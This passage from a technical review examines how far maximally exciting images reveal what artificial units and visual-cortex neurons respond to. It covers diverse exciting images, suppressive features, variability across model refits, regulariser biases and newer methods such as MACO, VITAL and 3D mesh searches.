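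These arguments don't justify replacing MEIs with top natural examples. The theorems extend to those examples too, because two functions can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and differ on most others. Natural examples pass the path-similarity test, but only because they are natural images. Examining weak and moderate responses as well as the highest ones addresses the mathematical problem more directly.

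### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues do not want researchers to stop using MEIs, although their title tells readers not to trust their eyes. In their conference poster, they describe the method as "best used for exploration / hypothesis generation". In this use, a researcher forms a hypothesis about a unit from its MEI and tests it with other evidence, rather than treating the MEI itself as proof of what the unit does with natural inputs.

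In the study of concept vectors by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the MEI for the "car" vector only suggested that the vector responded to a car's surroundings. A separate test with a second probe supported that reading, and could have shown it was wrong if the MEI had been misleading.

Using MEIs for confirmation is riskiest when a network's builders have a reason to mislead its inspectors. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone can alter a network to change its MEIs with little effect on its accuracy, and they advise outside auditors such as regulators not to rely on MEIs.

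The group also asks anyone who proposes a new method to run the path-similarity test, and recommends combining MEIs with other tools, including natural examples. Olah and colleagues had already recommended combining tools, so the two camps disagree less about practice than about what an MEI establishes by itself. Supporters of the first view take an MEI as evidence of a cause, which further tests can refine, whereas Geirhos and colleagues take it as evidence of how the network behaves on an unusual input. In their view, researchers still have to show that photographs produce the same behaviour.

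## The view that one optimum must give way to a set

Geirhos and colleagues' theorems concern how little a unit's highest and lowest responses reveal about the responses in between. Supporters of the third view object that many different images may reach the maximum itself, or come so close that the difference hardly matters, while a search returns only one.

### A cell with a circle of best images

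The clearest case is the complex cell, whose usual model adds the squared outputs of two striped filters, g₁ and g₂, a quarter of a cycle apart. Suppose each filter is a list of pixel weights with length 1, and the two are at right angles, so that g₁·g₂ = 0. The response to an image x is

f(x) = (g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)².

We can write any image as x = a g₁ + b g₂ + z, where z is the part of the image that neither filter picks up. The response is then a² + b², and the squared length of the image is a² + b² + ‖z‖². If the length can be at most 1, the response can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when z is zero and a² + b² = 1. The best images are therefore

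x = cos(φ) g₁ + sin(φ) g₂

for every angle φ from 0 to 360 degrees. They form a circle. Moving around it slides the stripes across the patch, and going halfway round swaps black and white. Any single MEI is one arbitrary point on this circle.

The starting noise determines which point the search finds. The gradient is 2a g₁ + 2b g₂, so each step multiplies a and b by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Noise with a = 0.03 and b = 0.04 leads to the image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Runs from different noise images end at different points all around the circle, so a researcher who compared them would notice that the position of the stripes doesn't matter.

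Real cells are unlikely to be so perfectly balanced. Suppose the second filter counts slightly less:

f(x) = (g₁·x)² + 0.8 (g₂·x)².

The response around the circle is now cos²φ + 0.8 sin²φ, which never falls below 0.8, so the cell still tolerates any position of the stripes. But each step increases a by a larger factor than b, so practically every run ends at g₁ or its negative. A simple cell with the filter g₁ also has g₁ as its MEI, so the MEI can't be used to tell the two kinds of cell apart. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, make the same argument with a model complex cell that adds up the responses of several slightly mismatched simple cells. Its response stays above 80% of the maximum at every position of the stripes, yet it has a unique best image. They conclude that the set of images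 that strongly excite a unit is more informative about it than the single best image.

### Starting from different photographs

One way to find more of the set is to start the search in different places. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for CaffeNet. A "grocery store" output has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront, and they suspected that a search from noise mixes fragments of the two. For each class, they:

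1. ran all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and recorded 4,096 activations from a late layer for each;
2. reduced these activations to two numbers per photograph, keeping similar photographs close together, and divided the photographs into ten clusters;
3. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster;
4. started a separate search from each average.

The searches for "bell pepper" produced a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The searches for "movie theater" produced rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. For units in the middle of the network, the group clustered the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that most excited each unit. They saw no noticeable variety in the first two layers, but variety increased from the third layer onwards.

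The starting images already contain this variety, so some of it may come from them and not from the unit. Some searches clearly overrode their starting images. One that began with a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper, and for one hidden unit, searches that began with a photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. But the starting image had a lasting effect on a search for "fishing reel", which began with a fish on grass and added more fish, not reels. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by hand, so the method can't establish how many kinds of image a unit responds to.

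### Rewarding difference

Another approach is to compute several images together and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this with a measure borrowed from style transfer, a technique for giving a photograph the style of a painting. For each image, the program takes every pair of channels in a layer, multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products:

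Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j).

The resulting table records which features occur together but not where. The program then subtracts the similarity between the images' tables from the score it maximizes.

This method changed the researchers' interpretation of one unit from the tops of dogs' heads to fur. It also produced several types of ball for another unit, and cats, foxes and cars for a third. However, the choice of measure limits the kinds of variety that a search can reveal. Sliding a pattern sideways barely changes the table, so this measure does little to push a search towards the different positions that a complex cell tolerates.

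Cadena and colleagues chose a measure that does depend on position. For a batch of images, they maximise

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

P(x) is the probability that a separate model assigns to x as a natural image, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the layer before the unit. The last term contains the smallest d between any two images in the batch, weighted by λ.

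They used the smallest distance because an average can be high even when the images form clusters. For example, four images spaced evenly around the complex cell's circle are 120 degrees apart on average. The average is the same for two identical images at one point and two at the opposite point, but their smallest distance is zero.

The group tried a range of values for λ and kept the largest that left the average activation above 80% of the maximum for the model complex cell and above 90% for units in trained networks. With λ at zero, four of six images for the complex cell were the same. With a suitable λ, the six images were spread evenly around the circle. When λ was too large, some images no longer excited the cell properly.

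They then applied the method to VGG-19, an image classifier, and found two broad types of unit. Texture detectors respond to a pattern wherever it appears. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. Shape detectors respond to a shape in a particular place, even if it is slightly distorted. One responded to circular shapes of various sizes and colours in the lower half of its receptive field.

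Two tests helped separate these types. In one, the group optimised an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit. This worked well for texture detectors but not for shape detectors. In the other, they averaged pairs of images from the unit's set, restored the contrast, and checked whether the result still excited the unit. A complex cell passes this test too, because the average of two points on its circle, rescaled to length 1, is another point on the circle (unless the two are opposite and cancel out). Texture detectors mostly failed, but shape detectors mostly passed, which suggests that shape detectors combine parts that can each shift a little.

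Cadena and colleagues found almost no texture detectors in the ResNet-50 layers they examined, although that network was trained on the same photographs and is about as accurate. They argue that ordinary MEIs would not have revealed this difference between the networks.

These methods all need a gradient. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* offers a way to map invariances without one.

### Twenty images for each mouse neuron

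In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) extended the inception loop in mouse primary visual cortex (V1) from one image per neuron to a set. For each neuron, they computed an MEI and then 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs), images made as different as possible from one another while each still drives the neuron strongly.

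The search starts from 20 copies of the MEI with different noise added, and minimises

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the distance in pixel values within the area that the MEI covers. An image that falls below 85% of the MEI's response adds a penalty, but an image above 85% earns nothing extra. The search can therefore give up any surplus response for more variety. For each neuron, the group kept the set with the largest λ at which all 20 images stayed above 85%.

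They showed the images to the same neurons in eight mice, presenting each VEI once and the MEI 20 times. Across 500 neurons, the average response to the VEIs was 75% of the response to the MEI, which is significantly below the predicted 85% but still strong.

A few excellent images among many useless ones could produce the same average, so in two other mice the group showed each of ten VEIs 20 times. Of 1,490 VEIs, 18% produced a response significantly below 85% of the MEI's. From that share, the group estimated that a typical VEI produced between 64% and 73% of the MEI's response. Most VEIs therefore seem to work, though less well than the model predicted.

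The VEIs might also have worked simply because they resembled the MEI. Distance from the MEI alone doesn't settle this, because in the model complex cell, two images of length 1 can be equally far from the MEI g₁ and produce different responses. At a distance of 1, an image on the circle still produces a response of 1, but an image reached by moving in a direction that neither filter picks up produces only 0.25.

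To test this in real neurons, Ding and colleagues made two sets of control images, all closer to the MEI than any of the VEIs were. One set consisted of versions of the MEI changed in random directions, and the other of patches of natural photographs. Across 318 neurons, the random changes produced only 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the natural patches 63%. The difference was clear across the group, but after correction for multiple tests it was significant in only about a fifth of individual neurons for the random changes and a sixth for the natural patches. Each image appeared only once, which limits what can be concluded about any one neuron.

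Another possibility was that mice see too poorly to distinguish the VEIs. To test this, the group trained a classifier to use the activity of the whole recorded population to identify which of two VEIs the mouse was seeing. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the differences between the images do reach V1, even though the target neuron responds strongly to both.

The group ran 41 million crops of natural images through the model, and only 0.006% produced at least 85% of the MEI's response. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops closely resembled the VEIs, so images like the VEIs do occur in nature, but the crops were less varied. This could mean that the photographs don't cover all the variations the neurons respond strongly to, or that the search adds variety of its own.

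### A fixed pattern beside a texture

Some neurons had nearly identical VEIs, as a simple cell would. A few had VEIs with the same stripes in different positions, as a complex cell would, and others had VEIs that looked like crops of a single texture. For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the set while the rest varied like crops of a texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

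To test the description, they built images from it. They first marked the pixels that varied most across a neuron's VEIs, which gave a variable region. They then optimised a large texture so that random crops of it, placed in that region, would excite the neuron. The rest of the image came unchanged from the MEI. They tried several sizes for the variable region and chose the one that best balanced a strong response against variety. For comparison, they also made images in which texture crops filled the whole receptive field. The living neurons responded as follows:

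| Images shown | Average response |
|---|---|
| Texture crops across the whole field | 31% of the response to the VEIs |
| Fixed part of the MEI beside texture crops | 86% of the response to the VEIs |
| MEI without its fixed part | 74% of the response to the full MEI |
| MEI without its variable part | 33% of the response to the full MEI |
| Two-part images with random photograph patches in the fixed part | 55% of the response to the original two-part images |
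| Two-part images with other neurons' textures in the variable part | 74% of the response to the original two-part images |

The whole-field texture clearly fails for most of these neurons. The two-part images have an advantage because they contain a piece of the MEI, and a large enough piece would guarantee success. The group therefore repeated the analysis without neurons whose images consisted mostly of the fixed part, and the responses were still strong. Removing the variable part reduced the response by two thirds, so the neurons do not simply ignore that region. They need a texture there and respond better to some textures than to others, but they tolerate shifts in the texture's position.

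Two alternative descriptions did worse: one in which both parts contained shifting textures, and one in which the fixed pattern and the texture overlapped across the whole field. Ding and colleagues also found similar results in recordings made with electrodes instead of a microscope, and in models trained only on trials with little eye movement. The two parts are therefore unlikely to come from mixed signals or eye movement.

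The purpose of the two parts is less certain. In the model, about 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part. This resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which may help to find the edges of objects. In photographs of birds, the bird's outline ran between the two parts more often in the crops that most excited a neuron in the model than in random crops. This effect was significant in about half of the neurons, and the reverse was significant in about 5%. These tests used predicted responses to photographs, so they support the idea that the neurons help to find boundaries but do not show that mice use them for this.

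The group also compared VEIs with a map of the connections between neurons in one mouse. Neurons tended to have more varied VEIs than the neurons that sent signals to them, as expected if the cortex builds invariance step by step. But the increase from sending to receiving neurons was only slightly larger than for nearby pairs with no connection (0.16 against 0.14 on a scale from simple to complex cells), and the data included only 19 sending neurons.

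### Can the search invent the variety?

A search that rewards differences between images will produce different images whether or not the unit has an interesting invariance. *Feature Visualization* warns that rewarding variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

The problem arises even in a linear unit. Suppose its weights have length 1, and we accept any image of length 1 that gives at least 85% of the maximum response. An image can then point up to about 32 degrees away from the weights, so it can have a component of length up to 0.53 in any direction that the unit ignores. Two images with opposite components of that length differ by 1.05, which is more than the length of either image. The set looks varied, although the unit has only one best image and responds less to every other image of length 1.

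The amount of variety therefore means little without a comparison. Cadena and colleagues compared VGG-19 with a copy that had random weights. While losing no more than 10% of the activation, they could at least double the smallest distance between images for every trained unit in one layer, and increase it a hundredfold for some. Units in the random copy allowed much less variety. The two networks had the same architecture and the search used the same diversity term, so training must have produced much of the tolerance.

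Ding and colleagues used a diversity index based on simulated cells, where 0 is the variety found for an ideal simple cell and 1 is that for an ideal complex cell. They also simulated 60 cells of each type, added noise to their responses to 5,000 photographs, fitted the usual network and ran the usual search. If noise or model fitting had created most of the variety, the simulated simple cells should have had images about as varied as those of real neurons. Their images were significantly less varied, and the real neurons were spread across the range between the two simulated types.

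The group also varied the method for 97 neurons. They started from pure noise instead of the MEI, retrained the models, used one network instead of the average of four, and tried a different architecture. They measured variety by the predicted activity of the whole population instead of by pixels. They also replaced the search with a small network that generates a continuous family of images. In every case, the new images resembled the neuron's original VEIs more than those of randomly chosen neurons, and the variety was comparable. This comparison is a fairly weak test, but it rules out a strong dependence on any one of these choices.

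Showing the images to the animal is a more direct test. If the model wrongly predicted that a neuron would tolerate some change, the neuron's real response should fall. The drop from 85% to 75% is consistent with some errors of this kind, but it is too small for most of the variety to be false.

Even when a neuron does respond to the image, a viewer could mistake a detail it ignores for one it prefers. Removing or swapping parts of the image, as Ding and colleagues did, can distinguish the two. In image classifiers, researchers can also check their interpretation against photographs, as in the fur example.

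The mouse experiments do not establish how common strong invariance is. In nine of the 14 mice, the group chose neurons to test from those whose VEIs were more varied than the size of their MEIs would predict. In the other five, they chose at random from the neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, which made up about 79% of those available. The main findings held in these five mice too.

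### A second feature, which suppresses the cell

Even a complete set of exciting images covers only the top of a unit's range. Many neurons fire at a steady rate when the animal sees a blank grey screen, so an image can also push their activity below that baseline. Consider a model neuron with baseline B and two features, g₁ and g₂, which are again at right angles and have length 1:

f(x) = B + max(g₁·x, 0) − max(g₂·x, 0).

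For images of length at most 1, the response is highest at x = g₁, where it is B + 1, and lowest at x = g₂, where it is B − 1. The MEI would be g₁ even if the suppressing feature g₂ were different or absent, so it doesn't show the half of the cell's tuning that lies below baseline. A search for the least exciting input would find g₂. In a linear unit, this second search would add nothing, because the least exciting input is the negative of the MEI.

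Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for such features in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. They fitted digital twins to the recorded neurons and kept the 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 whose responses the models predicted well. For each neuron, they computed most and least exciting inputs. They also predicted its responses to 1.2 million photographs and selected those with the highest and lowest predictions. All images had the same overall contrast within the receptive field, so a weak response could not be due to low overall contrast. Contrast could still affect responses in other ways, because a nonlinear cell's response also depends on how the contrast is arranged.

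They focused on neurons that respond in a graded way to many images. A neuron that barely responds to most photographs has little activity to suppress, so its weakest responses contain little information. For the graded neurons, the least activating images were as coherent as the most activating ones. In V1, the least activating images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width, position or texture. In V4, they showed particular contours, colours and textures.

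To check this impression, Karantzas and colleagues used DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures are. They applied it to 200,000 computer-generated scenes, each showing a simple textured object against a textured background. For all 168 graded neurons in V4, the ten least activating scenes resembled one another more than they resembled random scenes. In V1, this was true of 281 of 315. Standard models of V1 cells do not produce this structure. The least activating images of a simulated simple cell were its preferred stripes shifted in position, and those of a simulated complex cell had nothing in common.

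The group checked the predictions in two ways, first with photographs shown to the monkeys but kept out of the training data, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For each neuron, the model picked the photograph it predicted would produce the weakest response. In graded neurons, the recorded response to this photograph was usually low and below baseline. In the more selective neurons, the model could still identify the photograph that produced the strongest response, but not the one that produced the weakest.

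They also tested the extreme images on separately trained models, which for V4 had a different architecture. These models ranked the most exciting images near the top of 200,000 reference images and the least exciting ones near the bottom.

Neither check is as strong as showing the computed images to the animal, which the group did not do for the least exciting inputs. The weakest of 75 photographs is a much milder case than the weakest of 1.2 million, and separate models trained on the same recordings can share the same errors. The recordings do show that ordinary photographs can suppress these neurons, but the exact appearance of the least exciting inputs is still a prediction.

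Independent evidence suggests that particular images suppress neurons. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, report that neurons in the primate visual cortex have "two-tailed" responses to natural images, with some images driving a neuron unusually strongly and others unusually weakly. Karantzas and colleagues found the same general pattern in three visual areas of the mouse.

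A neuron's most and least activating images together partly predict its responses to other images. For each V4 neuron, Karantzas and colleagues scored the 200,000 computer-generated scenes by their similarity to the scene that activated it most and to the one that activated it least, then used the two scores to predict the digital twin's responses. In graded neurons, the scores explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the two extremes. Replacing only the least activating image also made the predictions worse, so that image adds information that the most activating one lacks.

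## How far the picture depends on the method

The same unit can have a different MEI if researchers start the search from different noise, refit the encoding model to the same recordings, or choose another regulariser. Ding and colleagues made several of these changes for their mouse neurons, and the new images still resembled the old ones. Other researchers have found much larger effects.

### Different starting points

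Runs that start from different noise can end in different images for two reasons. The unit may respond equally to all of the images, as a complex cell does to stripes in any position, in which case the variation reflects a property of the unit. Or some runs may have stopped on a lower peak. Comparing the final responses helps to tell these cases apart. For instance, some of Thompson and colleagues' text searches ended with responses far below the best search's, so they had clearly got stuck.

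In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent examined starting points in a model of the human brain. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts functional MRI signals, a measure of blood oxygen, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex. For pictures, it relies on features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and computed images for the visual areas V1 to V4 and for three regions known to respond to motion, faces and places.

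They maximised the average predicted response in the chosen region minus the average over the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the image's total energy. They subtracted the rest because maximising one region alone tended to excite many others. Each image was a greyscale still, repeated to make a video clip. They ran the search five times per region, for 3,000 steps each time.

The general type of image was stable across runs. All five runs for the motion area produced sharp radial or diagonal streaks, like those in a long-exposure photograph of something moving, even though the search could produce only still images. Images for the face area contained eyes, noses or jaws, arranged differently each time. Images for the place area were the most consistent but also the hardest to interpret, with parallel straight lines but no recognisable building or landscape. The patterns grew larger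 from V1 to V4, but individual images for V1 and V2 were sometimes impossible to tell apart.

Five runs is a small sample, and Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images on display with the clearest face their method had ever produced. The display therefore somewhat exaggerates how clear a typical run is. The image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend looking at all the runs to choose a representative image instead of taking the one with the highest predicted response. But a researcher who already knows that a region responds to faces may then pick the most face-like image, and readers need to see every run to judge how typical it is.

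The predicted response of the face area was 0.339 for the optimised image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. The gap between the first two is large, but it is based on a single photograph. When the search could also use colour, a fine coloured texture covered the face, but the predicted response was almost the same, at 0.343, so the artefact could not be detected from the size of the response.

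The choice of target also affected the results. Because the target penalises responses elsewhere, the image made for V1 was not necessarily the one that excited V1 most. The image made for V2 excited V1 slightly more (0.158 against 0.155).

When searches start from pictures instead of noise, their results may look alike because they share a starting image. *NeuroVolve* (2025), a method for evolving images towards chosen brain responses in a particular person, started everyone's searches from the same 1,000 images. To check for this, the study took each person's 50 best results for a region and counted how many starting images each pair of people had in common. Chance alone would give 2.5, and in no region was the overlap significantly higher. Particular starting images are therefore unlikely to explain the similarities, although all 1,000 could share a general style that carries over into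 the results.

Variation between runs can also be useful. Carloni (2025) used it in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* to show different facets of what a network had learned from natural images.

### Refitting the model

An encoding model is only one of many networks that could fit the same recordings. If the brightnesses of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training photograph, then three models of a cell's response, x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, make identical predictions for all the photographs. But among inputs of length 1, their MEIs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). More photographs of the same kind would not show which model is right, but the cell's response to the input (1, 0) would.

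Averaging the gradients of several fitted models, as Walker and Sinz did, is a cautious way to handle this problem. The first two models' gradients average to the direction (0.71, 0.71), and that input gives a response of 0.71 whichever of the three models is correct. The input (1, 0) would give 1 if the first model is correct but 0 if the second is.

Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, tested how much models differ when fitted to the same recordings, which came from the primary visual cortex of seven mice looking at natural images. Each model had a core, which computes features shared by all neurons, and a readout, which gives each neuron its own weights on those features. For each design, they trained three copies that differed only in their initial weights and measured how well the copies' predicted responses correlated.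 They also gave each copy artificial striped patterns as input and measured properties such as how strongly a neuron's predicted response depends on the stripes' orientation.

| Readout | Correlation of predicted responses | Disagreement on orientation tuning | Disagreement on phase invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Newer type, no penalty on weights | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
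| Newer type, strong penalty | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Newer type, penalty adjusted for each neuron | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 |

Disagreement here is the average difference between two copies' values for the same neuron, divided by the average distance between a neuron's value and the mean of all neurons. A score of 0 means the copies agree perfectly, and a score of 1 means that one copy's value for a neuron predicts the other copy's value no better than the mean of all neurons does.

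Overall responses were fairly consistent across copies, but tuning to stripes was much less so. Phase invariance, which measures how little a response depends on the position of the stripes, separates complex cells from simple ones, so two copies of the same model could classify the same neuron differently. The newer readout without a penalty predicted recorded responses better than the older one, but its copies were less consistent on every property in the table. A strong penalty raised the correlation between copies but made their tuning less consistent, because it pulled each neuron's predicted responses towards their mean.

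One cause is redundancy in the core. If two features are identical, the model makes the same predictions whether it puts all the weight on one, all on the other, or half on each. Turishcheva and colleagues could remove between a third and a half of the core's channels without making predictions worse. They did not compare MEIs between copies, and they count MEIs among the model properties that experiments on animals have confirmed. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about finer claims made from models, but only indirect evidence that MEIs are unstable.

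Some disagreement may come from the neurons themselves. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, added a term to training that pulls the neurons' readout weights into groups. They checked whether separately trained models put the same neurons together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the marmoset retina, which is known to contain distinct cell types, agreement reached 0.96. In the mouse visual cortex, the new term doubled agreement without harming predictions, but no number of groups stood out. Nellen and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably form a continuum, in which case there are no correct groups to find. Strengthening the term further made the groups look cleaner in a plot, but predictions became worse and agreement stopped improving.

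The architecture can matter too. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the same recordings from freely moving mice, varying only the part that processes the video frames. Two of the models predicted responses almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when a simple classifier used their internal features to identify which of eight orientations a pattern had, it was right 78% of the time for the first model and 61% for the second. Across all eight models, better predictions tended to go with better identification of orientation (r = 0.79), so the prediction score is informative but incomplete. Lima and colleagues examined internal features, not the predicted responses of single neurons, and models with different features can still produce the same MEI, so their result doesn't show that the models' MEIs would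 differ.

### A penalty that reverses a preference

A regulariser can change what a unit seems to prefer even when the model is perfect and the search finds the exact optimum. Let L be the amount of low-frequency pattern in an image, such as broad shapes, and H the amount of high-frequency pattern, such as fine stripes. Consider a unit with the response L + 2H, which is twice as sensitive to fine detail as to broad shapes. A typical regulariser penalises both, but high frequencies more, so the search maximises

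L + 2H − ½L² − ½λH²,

where λ sets the extra penalty on fine detail. The slope with respect to L is 1 − L, which is zero at L = 1. The slope with respect to H is 2 − λH, which is zero at H = 2/λ.

If λ is 1, the image has L = 1 and H = 2, which correctly shows the unit's preference for fine detail. If λ is 2, L and H are equal. If λ is 10, H falls to 0.2 and the image contains five times as much low-frequency pattern as high. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects broad shapes.

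Comparisons between units can remain accurate despite this distortion. A second unit, with the response 2L + H, does prefer broad shapes. With λ at 10, its image has L = 2 and H = 0.1. Both units' images look coarse, but the ratio of fine to coarse pattern is four times as high in the first unit's image (0.2 against 0.05), just as it is in the units' true preferences (2 against 0.5). This is a good reason to use the same settings for every unit, as Bladon and Bent did for their seven brain regions. The growth in pattern size they found from V1 to V4 is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute size of the patterns. Bladon and Bent built each image from a 64 by 64 grid of waves before enlarging it to 256 by 256 pixels, so no region's image could contain the finest detail, whatever the region prefers.

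Restricting fine detail can distort the picture, but it can also make it more specific to the target. In another test, Bladon and Bent compared a search that started at full resolution with one that started at low resolution and added detail in stages. The ratio of the face area's predicted response to the average response of the other regions was 3.59 for the first search and 13.33 for the second. A viewer can't tell from one finished picture whether a regulariser has removed noise or something the unit prefers.

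Settings that suit photographs may also fail on other kinds of images. Carloni found that simple activation maximisation gave too little insight into networks trained on medical images, and that a network's accuracy could rise while the pictures made from it became harder to interpret.

### Making the picture resemble a photograph

Some methods not only discourage unnatural patterns but also require the picture to share measured properties with photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) developed one in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, after finding that the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues worked poorly on a vision transformer. Averaged over 1,000 classes, the Fourier method's pictures had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, a problem the group did not see in older networks.

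Their method is called MACO. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average across a large collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free.

Here r is the list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The group chose to optimise phase because experiments on human vision had found that people rely on phase more than magnitude to recognise objects. At each step, the program adds a little noise to the image and takes a random crop.

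MACO fixes the amounts of L and H from the earlier example before the search begins. Its full images all contain the same total amount of fine detail, so readers can't infer a unit's preference from that amount, though they can still learn from how the detail is arranged. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to show some features, including misleading cues that a network has learned.

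They compared 500 MACO pictures with 500 from the older Fourier method for each of three networks. One measure was the distance between a picture and photographs of its class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. For a vision transformer called FlexiViT, this distance was 1,473 with MACO and 1,815 with the older method. They also tested the pictures on six other classifiers. These identified the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO pictures and 20% to 64% of the others, depending on the networks involved.

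These scores reward features that networks have in common, so a faithful picture of a feature peculiar to one network could score badly. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the average response rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs of their class.

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, changes the picture until its activations in a few chosen layers have the same distribution as those for a set of reference images, instead of maximising the unit's response. For an output unit, the reference images are photographs of the class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that most excite it.

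Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 0 and 3 for the picture and 2, 1 and 4 for a reference. VITAL pairs them by rank, so the 5 should become 4, the 3 should become 2 and the 0 should become 1. The error is the mean of the squared differences, which is 1 here, and the program uses its gradient to adjust the pixels. Pairing by rank copies how strongly and how often a feature appears, but not where. A picture covered in eyes would have too many high activations in an "eye" channel, unless the references were also covered in eyes.

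For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. For example, photographs of birds may activate channels for grass that contribute nothing to a "beak" unit, and the weighting makes VITAL less likely to copy the grass.

Görgün and colleagues checked whether the network assigned each picture to the intended class. They also asked CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, to identify the class:

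| Network and method | Recognised by the network itself | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50, MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50, VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50, real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| Vision transformer, Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| Vision transformer, VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Vision transformer, real photographs | – | 64.8% |

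VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but the method has an advantage because it copies from photographs of the right class. A high score shows that it reproduced something those photographs share, which may not be what the unit uses. The misleading cow on grass that Geirhos and colleagues imagined could also score highly. Weighting the activations by their contribution reduces this risk if the contributions are estimated accurately.

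The low scores for MACO are surprising, since other networks recognised most of its pictures in the tests by Fel and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that picture quality depends heavily on how a researcher sets up the method.

### Changing what the search can build

Another way to test a picture is to look for the same feature in a different search space. *Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) searches over three-dimensional objects instead of pixels. Each object is a mesh of small triangles. A differentiable renderer, graphics software that can also supply gradients, turns the mesh into an image, and an encoding model of the macaque visual area V4 predicts a neuron's response to it. The search uses the gradient of that prediction to move the corners of the triangles.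 It starts from a flat sheet or a sphere, and penalties keep the surface smooth and the triangles similar in size. The objects have no texture or colour of their own.

Elumalai and colleagues first tested the method on simulated simple and complex cells, whose best stimuli they knew. It recovered the right striped patterns, and for the complex cell, different starting points gave stripes in different positions. They then hand-picked V4 neurons whose pixel-based MEIs looked like shapes. The rendered objects closely resembled those MEIs but excited the model less. They attribute the weaker response to the objects' lack of texture. This is plausible because V4 neurons are thought to respond to both texture and shape, but the penalties on the mesh may also contribute.

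The resemblance suggests that these shapes do not appear just because the search was done in pixels. The evidence is only partly independent, because the same encoding model produced both sets of images and the group had picked neurons that suited the method. One advantage of the objects is that researchers can rotate them or move the light without changing anything else. For one neuron, the model predicted a strong response across moderate rotations, but mainly when the light came from near the front, towards the upper right. The object's curved shape was visible under almost every light, so the curve alone did not explain the predicted response.

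Generators affect pictures even more visibly, which is why Bladon and Bent avoided them. Wang and Ponce ran parallel searches on macaque neurons, using DeePSim for textures and BigGAN for objects. When both searches succeed, the two pictures can be compared directly to see whether they show the same preference.

For one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass. The site responded about equally to both. The animal's neck had a curved edge like the one in the DeePSim picture, which suggests that the site responded to the curve. Someone who had seen only the BigGAN picture might have concluded that the site detected birds.

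Across all the sites, the evidence for shared features is statistically clear but weak. Wang and Ponce compared the final pictures using the features of an artificial network. The average similarity was 0.414 for two pictures from the same site and 0.397 for pictures from different sites, a small difference given that the similarity of individual pairs typically varied by about 0.08. They also mapped which parts of the pictures best predicted a site's activity. The median correlation between two maps was 0.13 for the same site and close to zero for different sites. The overall look of a picture therefore depends far more on the generator than on the neurons. Wang and Ponce think that neurons respond to local features found in many different objects, but they do not rule out that some respond to unrelated things.

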